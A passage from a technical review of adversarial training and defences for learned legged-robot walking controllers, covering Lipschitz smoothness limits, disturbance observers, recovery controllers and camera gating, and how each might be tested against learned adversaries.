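A common objection to training against attacks is that it makes a robot move too cautiously. If attacks could topple the robot at any moment, the safest policy may be to walk slowly with bent legs, or hardly walk at all.

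*Keep on Going* gives direct evidence that this can happen. The study trained walking controllers against the selective adversary and, for comparison, against a persistent one that attacked at every step, with perturbation limits of one to four times the original. It then tested the controllers without disturbances. As the limit rose, the controllers trained against persistent attacks lost performance faster than those trained against selective attacks. They also did worse than a controller trained with random disturbances.

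Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the controller is attacked in training. Under constant attack, it gets little practice at normal walking and can learn to be defensive all the time instead of fixing particular weaknesses. A selective adversary doesn't attack while the controller is stable, which leaves plenty of time for that practice. At the original limit, the controller trained against selective attacks followed its commanded speed better than the randomised one, even without disturbances. In the published version, its average error was 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.25 m/s for the randomised controller. The earlier version reports a much smaller improvement, from 0.206 to 0.195 m/s.

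TopA also became faster. On a real indoor course of about 100 metres, with narrow corridors and changes of floor, the controller trained against attacks took 3.1 minutes, while the one trained without them took about 6 minutes. However, the robot used 5% to 12% more torque with the more robust controller in the five simulated walking and turning tests in which neither controller fell.

How timid the controller becomes therefore depends on how much the adversary is allowed to do. Shi and colleagues limit how often the controller faces the adversary, Long and colleagues penalize the adversary for using force, and the humanoid study penalizes it for each step it attacks.

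Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. They compare the problem to crossing a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance in an open field, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible, and then the agent has nothing to learn from it except to stay away. Their rule requires every attack to leave enough reward within reach:

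$$V_{\text{attack}} \ge V_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(V_{\text{normal}} - V_{\text{worst}})$$

Here the $V$ terms are the most reward an agent could still collect from that point on under the chosen attack, the worst possible attack, and no attack. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If an agent could collect 100 points without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with $\alpha = 0.6$ the chosen attack must leave it able to collect at least 68.

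In a small grid world with dangerous squares, an agent that planned for the worst case avoided the path to the goal, but with the rule it planned a route there. Schott and colleagues fine-tuned agents against false observations on HalfCheetah, the simulated running figure. The best agents, which used an $\alpha$ of 0.6, outperformed agents trained at a fixed or random attack strength, both under attack and without one. However, HalfCheetah is far simpler than ANYmal, and each setting had only three training runs.

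A second objection, also supported by this experiment, is that the controller may overfit to one opponent. Agents trained at a single attack strength did well at that strength but noticeably worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with a random mixture of strengths helped, but less than adapting the strength to the situation.

Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, found a similar problem with a simulated lunar lander. They trained a controller with random disturbances, then let an adversary choose the disturbances within the same limits. The adversary made the landings much less accurate, even though the controller's inputs included the disturbances. Training the controller and the adversary in turn made the controller more robust to large disturbances, including some beyond the training limits,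 but it then landed less precisely in mild conditions.

Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe this as partial specialisation and call their results preliminary. They recommend mixing calm, random and adversarial conditions throughout training. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning comes close to this mix, since random disturbances made up the other 95% of training. This may be why the perceptive field policy's speed tracking hardly changed.

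## Smoother networks, disturbance estimates and fallback controllers

Retraining a controller against attacks changes its weights but not its structure. Other defences limit how strongly the network reacts to its inputs, or add software that runs alongside it as the robot walks. Most were designed and tested for payloads, shoves and dirty cameras rather than attacks.

### A cap on the network's sensitivity

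A false sensor reading does harm only if the network turns it into movement. If a controller $\pi$ has a Lipschitz constant of $K$, its output changes by at most $K$ times the change in its observations.

A tilt error of three degrees changes the gravity reading by about 0.05. That error can shift a joint target by up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) if $K$ is 10, but by no more than 6 degrees if $K$ is 2. Shi and colleagues used a similar limit to smooth their adversary's output, but here the limit applies to the walking controller.

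In *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to two-legged robots. They wanted to stop jittery movements that work in simulation but demand more torque than real motors can produce. Their training maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_{o} \log \pi(a \mid o) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the usual expected reward. The second term penalises the controller when a small change in the observation $o$ greatly changes the probability of its action $a$. In simulation, the penalty cut a measure of jitter in the actions from 42.19 to 3.21 and energy use by 42%. The reward for following commands fell by about 10%, from 28.87 to 26.03.

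The penalty doesn't guarantee a cap on the gradient, because Chen and colleagues replace the largest gradient in any state, which is intractable to compute, with an average over the states that the robot visits in training. The average can be low even if the network is very sensitive in a few states, and an adversary could learn to steer the robot into them.

Smoothness penalties are still used on humanoids, for example in *DAMP* (2026). But a single limit may not be enough, because a robot may need to react stiffly in one direction and softly in another. In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) set a separate limit for each direction, derived from how stiff the robot should be. They report steadier walking and better resistance to impacts.

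### How a tight cap can make a held error worse

If a false lean and a real one produce the same readings, the network must react the same way to both, so a cap that halves its reaction to the false lean also halves its reaction to the real one.

The inverted pendulum shows the cost. Suppose that the controller moves the point of support by $K$ times the measured lean, and that the measurement is wrong by $e$. Apart from a damping term that lets the motion settle,

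$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\left(x - K(x + e)\right)$$

If $K$ is 1 or less, the support never gets ahead of the mass, so the controller can't bring the robot upright even with perfect sensors. If $K$ is above 1 and the error stays constant, the robot settles at a lean of

$$x = -\frac{K}{K-1}\,e$$

For a mass half a metre up, a three-degree error makes $e$ about 2.6 centimetres. With $K$ at 3, the support first moves 7.9 centimetres the wrong way, and the robot settles 3.9 centimetres off balance. A tighter cap, with $K$ at 1.5, halves the first movement to 3.9 centimetres but doubles the final imbalance to 7.9.

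This calculation is only about a pendulum, but it suggests that smoothness limits help most against noise that changes too fast for the robot to settle, and least against an error an adversary holds in one direction.

A low cap suppresses the effects of noise, and a higher one allows a strong reaction when the robot needs it. An adaptive cap is meant to avoid a fixed compromise between the two. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to build the cap into the network by rescaling the network's output according to the size of its gradient. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* (Zhang, Nie and Gao) applies this method to the walking controller and trains a second network to adjust the cap as the robot walks.

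They tested the controller on a Unitree Go1, which crossed soft sand, slippery pebbles and sponge pads. The robot's joints fluctuated less than under the comparison controllers, and it followed its commanded speed more accurately. Pushes did not noticeably change its path. The project page describes no test against an adversary. If the second network reads the same sensors as the first, an adversary might be able to raise the cap before exploiting it, or lower it just when the robot needs to react.

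*LipsNet++* treats noisy observations and an oversensitive network as separate causes of jitter, and adds a filter that learns which frequencies to remove from the observations. Such a filter would probably do little against the tilt errors of Shi and colleagues, which take at least 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other and so change about as slowly as the real movements the filter has to let through.

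Smoothness also differs from robustness to forces or faults. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) smooths the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, and its tests include a real four-legged robot. Smoothing the critic makes the walking network smoother too, but the paper notes that smoother actions do not by themselves imply robustness when the robot's physics changes.

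### Estimating a force that no sensor measures

A disturbance observer is software that compares the robot's motion with the motion a physical model predicts. It attributes the difference to an unseen disturbance, which the controller can then counteract.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built such an observer for the Lite3, a four-legged robot weighing 11.6 kg. It combines payloads, weak motors and outside forces into one unknown torque per joint, $\tau_d$. If the simplified model holds, the estimate $\hat{\tau}_d$ follows the true value according to

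$$\dot{\hat{\tau}}_d = L\,(\tau_d - \hat{\tau}_d)$$

The controller subtracts the estimate from the motor torques, and the walking network receives it as an extra input. If the disturbance never changes faster than $\bar{d}$ per second, the error eventually stays within $\bar{d}/L$. A constant load therefore leaves no lasting error in this model.

Although the network had trained on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass, the real robot walked with a constant load of 11.5 kg on its back, nearly its own weight. With a comparison controller that lacked the observer, it could carry only 7.5 kg. With the observer, the robot also stepped down 16 centimetres in all five trials, while the comparison controller failed every trial at 10 centimetres or more.

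In simulation, Han and colleagues pushed the robot sideways with 80 N, about 70% of its weight, for 0.48 seconds. It was walking normally again 72 milliseconds after the push ended, compared with 204 and 300 milliseconds for two other learned controllers. The observer can't be the only reason for the quick recovery, because Han and colleagues set $L$ to 1 per second, and in 0.48 seconds the estimate reaches only about 38% of a constant disturbance. They attribute the recovery to the network and the compensation working together.

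An adversary could exploit this delay by reversing a disturbance after the observer has adapted to it. Suppose the adversary applies 5 Nm to a joint for three seconds. The estimate reaches 4.75 Nm, and the compensation cancels nearly all of the disturbance. When the disturbance reverses, the old compensation acts in the same direction, and the two add up to 9.75 Nm. For about 0.7 seconds, the joint faces a larger disturbance than it would have without the observer. The network trained with the observer running, so it may have learned to compensate for some of this effect, but a test with a single push at a fixed time can't show whether it did.

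*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the disturbance estimate to the walking network of a two-legged robot, the Unitree G1, without subtracting it from the torques. The observer has a gain of 3 per second, and a filter then removes changes faster than about one cycle per second. Together they make the estimate lag a steadily changing force by a little over half a second, or 28 control steps. Raising the gain would shorten the delay but also amplify sensor noise.

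The G1 trained with forces of up to 40 N on its torso. In simulated tests with forces of up to 60 N, it drifted less and followed its commanded speed better than it did with a controller that lacked the estimate. On the real robot, Lyu and colleagues attached up to 4 kg to one hand, and the robot leaned away from the load to compensate. They also pushed and pulled the robot by hand as it stood. They acknowledge that the observer responds late to sudden pushes and that the design can make the controller somewhat conservative.

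An observer can also be a trained network. *Enhancing Robustness of Locomotion Policy for Quadrupedal Robot With Deep Disturbance Observer* (2025) adds one to a four-legged robot's walking controller and reports better speed tracking in a second simulator and on a real robot. The tests used uncertain conditions but did not include conditions chosen to mislead the observer.

### Learning a rhythm that the attacker can change

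A controller can anticipate a force that repeats. In *Adaptive MPC-based quadrupedal robot control under periodic disturbances*, Pestova, Osokin and colleagues (2025) added an estimator to a predictive controller for a simulated Unitree A1 robot. The estimator separates the unknown force into a steady part and a part that rises and falls regularly, and the controller compensates for both. The table shows the squared speed-tracking error in three of their six tests.

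| Disturbance | No compensation | Steady part only | Steady and periodic parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady 10 N | 1.222 | 1.261 | 1.290 |
| Steady 10 N plus 15 N at 0.33 Hz | 6.694 | 6.035 | 2.728 |
| Steady 10 N plus 15 N at 0.5 Hz | 15.468 | 15.351 | 4.264 |

In the fastest test, compensating only for the steady part hardly helped, because a force that keeps reversing averages out to almost zero over a long period. The full method cut the error by 72%. With no periodic force, it did slightly worse than no compensation.

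Pestova and colleagues say that the estimate relies on past data, so it takes time to adjust after a sudden change, and that the method doesn't suit random disturbances. An adversary could push in a steady rhythm until the estimator has learned it, then shift the rhythm by half a cycle. If the controller had been cancelling a 15 N force perfectly, its compensation would now add to the push, and the robot would face the equivalent of 30 N until the estimate adjusted. Nobody has reported trying this, and 30 N might not be enough to topple the robot.

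### When the false reading comes from the tilt sensor

During a real push the sensors are right, so a disturbance observer's estimate moves towards the true force, but a wrong tilt reading moves the estimate towards a force that doesn't exist.

Suppose a 50 kg robot stands upright but its sensors report a three-degree lean to the left. The physical model predicts that the robot is accelerating to the left. It isn't, so the observer estimates a rightward push of about 26 N, and the controller compensates by pushing left, which is wrong because the robot is upright.

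The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because the ordinary balance control reacts to the same false lean by pushing right, which in the pendulum model partly cancels the push from the disturbance estimate. But if the adversary reverses the false lean, the balance control changes direction almost at once while the estimate lags, so for a while both push the same way. A real controller that works joint by joint may respond differently. Han and colleagues use the measured orientation to help reconstruct the forces on the feet, so a false tilt could affect their system, but neither they nor Lyu and colleagues tested one.

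Some evidence suggests that a bad disturbance estimate can make a robot fall. Han and colleagues also trained a version of their controller that calculated the disturbance directly from reconstructed accelerations, without the observer. With this version, the real Lite3 quickly lost stability and fell, which they attribute to sensor noise and reconstruction errors. No adversary was involved. The observer in the final design smooths out much of that noise, but a slow, deliberate error would be harder to smooth out.

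### Switching to a recovery controller

A robot can also carry two controllers and change between them when it gets into trouble. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, did this on a four-legged Unitree Go2. One controller follows commands and gives way to pushes by an adjustable amount. The other abandons the commands and tries to get the feet back under the body as fast as possible. During training, it aims to shift the centre of its supporting feet sideways by

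$$\delta y = \sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}\;v_y + \frac{F_y\, z}{m g}$$

where $z$ is the height of the base, $v_y$ its sideways speed, $F_y$ the sideways force and $m$ the robot's mass. If a 15 kg robot with its base 25 centimetres up is moving sideways at 0.5 m/s under a 100 N push, the target is 25 centimetres away. The recovery controller also turns the robot so that the force acts along its body, where it has more support.

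A third network, the safety critic, selects which controller runs. To train it, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues collected the robot's states from the last 150 time steps before each simulated fall under the ordinary controller. They started the recovery controller from those states and recorded whether it kept the robot from falling. The critic learned to predict the outcome as a number between 0 and 1. When the number drops below 0.9, the recovery controller takes over.

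| Force on the simulated robot | SAC-Loco | FACET | HAC-Loco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100 N | 100% | 99.96% | 99.74% |
| 200 to 300 N | 99.30% | 80.84% | 67.31% |
| 500 to 600 N | 84.11% | 35.93% | 18.22% |

FACET and HAC-Loco are earlier learned controllers that also yield to forces. The strongest pushes are about four times the robot's weight. The critic matters most when the forces are large. Between 300 and 600 N, the success rate fell from 90.77% to 68.38% when a simple rule replaced the critic. The rule switched when the base rolled or pitched faster than 1 rad/s.

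In the hardware test, a person pulled the robot with a rope and tried to make it fall. The two earlier controllers each fell five times, at average peak forces of 194 N and 120 N, while SAC-Loco never fell. This was closer to a real attack than most tests, because the person could watch the robot and adapt instead of applying a preset push. But only three of the 100 volunteers in Shi and colleagues' contest toppled a much weaker controller, so surviving a human attacker is only modest evidence that a controller would survive a learned one.

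Small errors might not set off the critic at first. Its inputs include the gravity direction, but it was trained on falls caused by forces. Training also added random errors of up to 0.1, or nearly six degrees, to each component of the gravity reading, so a false tilt of three degrees would look like ordinary noise. The critic would more likely react once the robot had begun to roll, because the attack of Shi and colleagues doesn't alter the measured rotation speed. That might still be early enough, but the recovery controller receives the same false tilt, and an adversary could have chosen a moment when the robot can't recover.

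A more direct check would compare the tilt reading with the gyroscope's reading. If the tilt error grows at 15 degrees per second, the fastest rate that Shi and colleagues allowed, the tilt reading changes in a way that the gyroscope doesn't register. An adversary could respond by changing the error more slowly, but this might also weaken the attack.

An adversary could target the switch between controllers. The robot returns to the ordinary controller as soon as the critic's output rises above 0.9 again, so an adversary that kept the output close to 0.9 might make the robot alternate between two controllers with different goals.

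### Ignoring the camera when it looks wrong

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) protects another channel open to attack, the perception of terrain. Its Go2 robot has a depth camera and can leap gaps and climb platforms. One network turns the depth images into a description of the ground and estimates its own uncertainty. A second network, the gate, uses both to produce a score between 0 and 1. When the score falls below 0.5, the robot discards the camera data and walks by feel. It uses the camera again only when the score reaches 0.8, and the difference between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

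The robot also has to learn to walk by feel, so Wang and colleagues hid the terrain data in some training runs on ordinary ground. Without that step, the robot completed none of its simulated runs under strong visual corruption. With that step but without the gate, it completed 73% to 96%, depending on the terrain. With both, it completed 95% to 100%.

The gate is less reliable with unfamiliar corruption. It missed 3.1% of corrupted time steps with the types of corruption used in training, which were blocked images, random noise and large rectangles. It missed 24% with stripes and elliptical reflections, which were absent from training. False alarms were rare in both cases, at 0.4% or less.

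On the real robot, covering the lens, dazzling the camera and replacing the image with zeros caused only one failure, in one of five fast climbs under a flashlight. With motion blur, the hardest condition, the robot succeeded on stairs in three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. Blurring averages successive images, so the blurred image can still look like stairs in slightly the wrong place. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the gate stayed open in those trials, but the result suggests that plausible errors are more worrying than dramatic ones.

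The gate would not stop Shi and colleagues' attack on the real ANYmal, because that attack did not alter the terrain data. Once the Go2 discards its camera data, it depends even more on its sense of tilt. An adversary could also trigger the fallback controller on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained the fallback only on ordinary ground, because a robot can't plan a leap over a gap that it can't see. Blinding the camera just before a leap might therefore do more harm than any subtle error.

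### Training an adversary against the defence

The tests described for these walking robots used preset forces, random disturbances, artificial image corruption and people. None used an adversary trained against the defence. *Keep on Going* showed that a humanoid controller can do well under random disturbances and still fail every time under a learned attack.

Attacks on Lipschitz-limited networks exist for simpler tasks that don't involve slipping or misplaced footsteps. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, used gradients to compute attacks on controllers for a pendulum and for the video game Pong. The pendulum attacks covered four successive windows of 50 samples, so they were sequences rather than single errors.

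The same could be done for walking robots with few additions to existing methods. PACE, ADAPT, SAC-Loco and PROOF all trained with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. In Shi and colleagues' method, the adversary's simulated environment can include an observer, critic or gate alongside the walking controller. The adversary should also receive the defence's internal values, such as the current force estimate or the gate's score. Otherwise it would have to guess when the defence is lagging or about to switch, and might fail only because it lacked this information.

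Tests of a defence should use the same perturbation limits with and without it, and should include false tilt readings as well as forces. For PACE, it might be most informative to compare an adversary that can reverse its force quickly with one that must change it slowly. If only the first topples the robot, the delay in the observer's estimate is a likely cause. Running both adversaries against the same controller without the observer would show whether the observer had helped or hurt.
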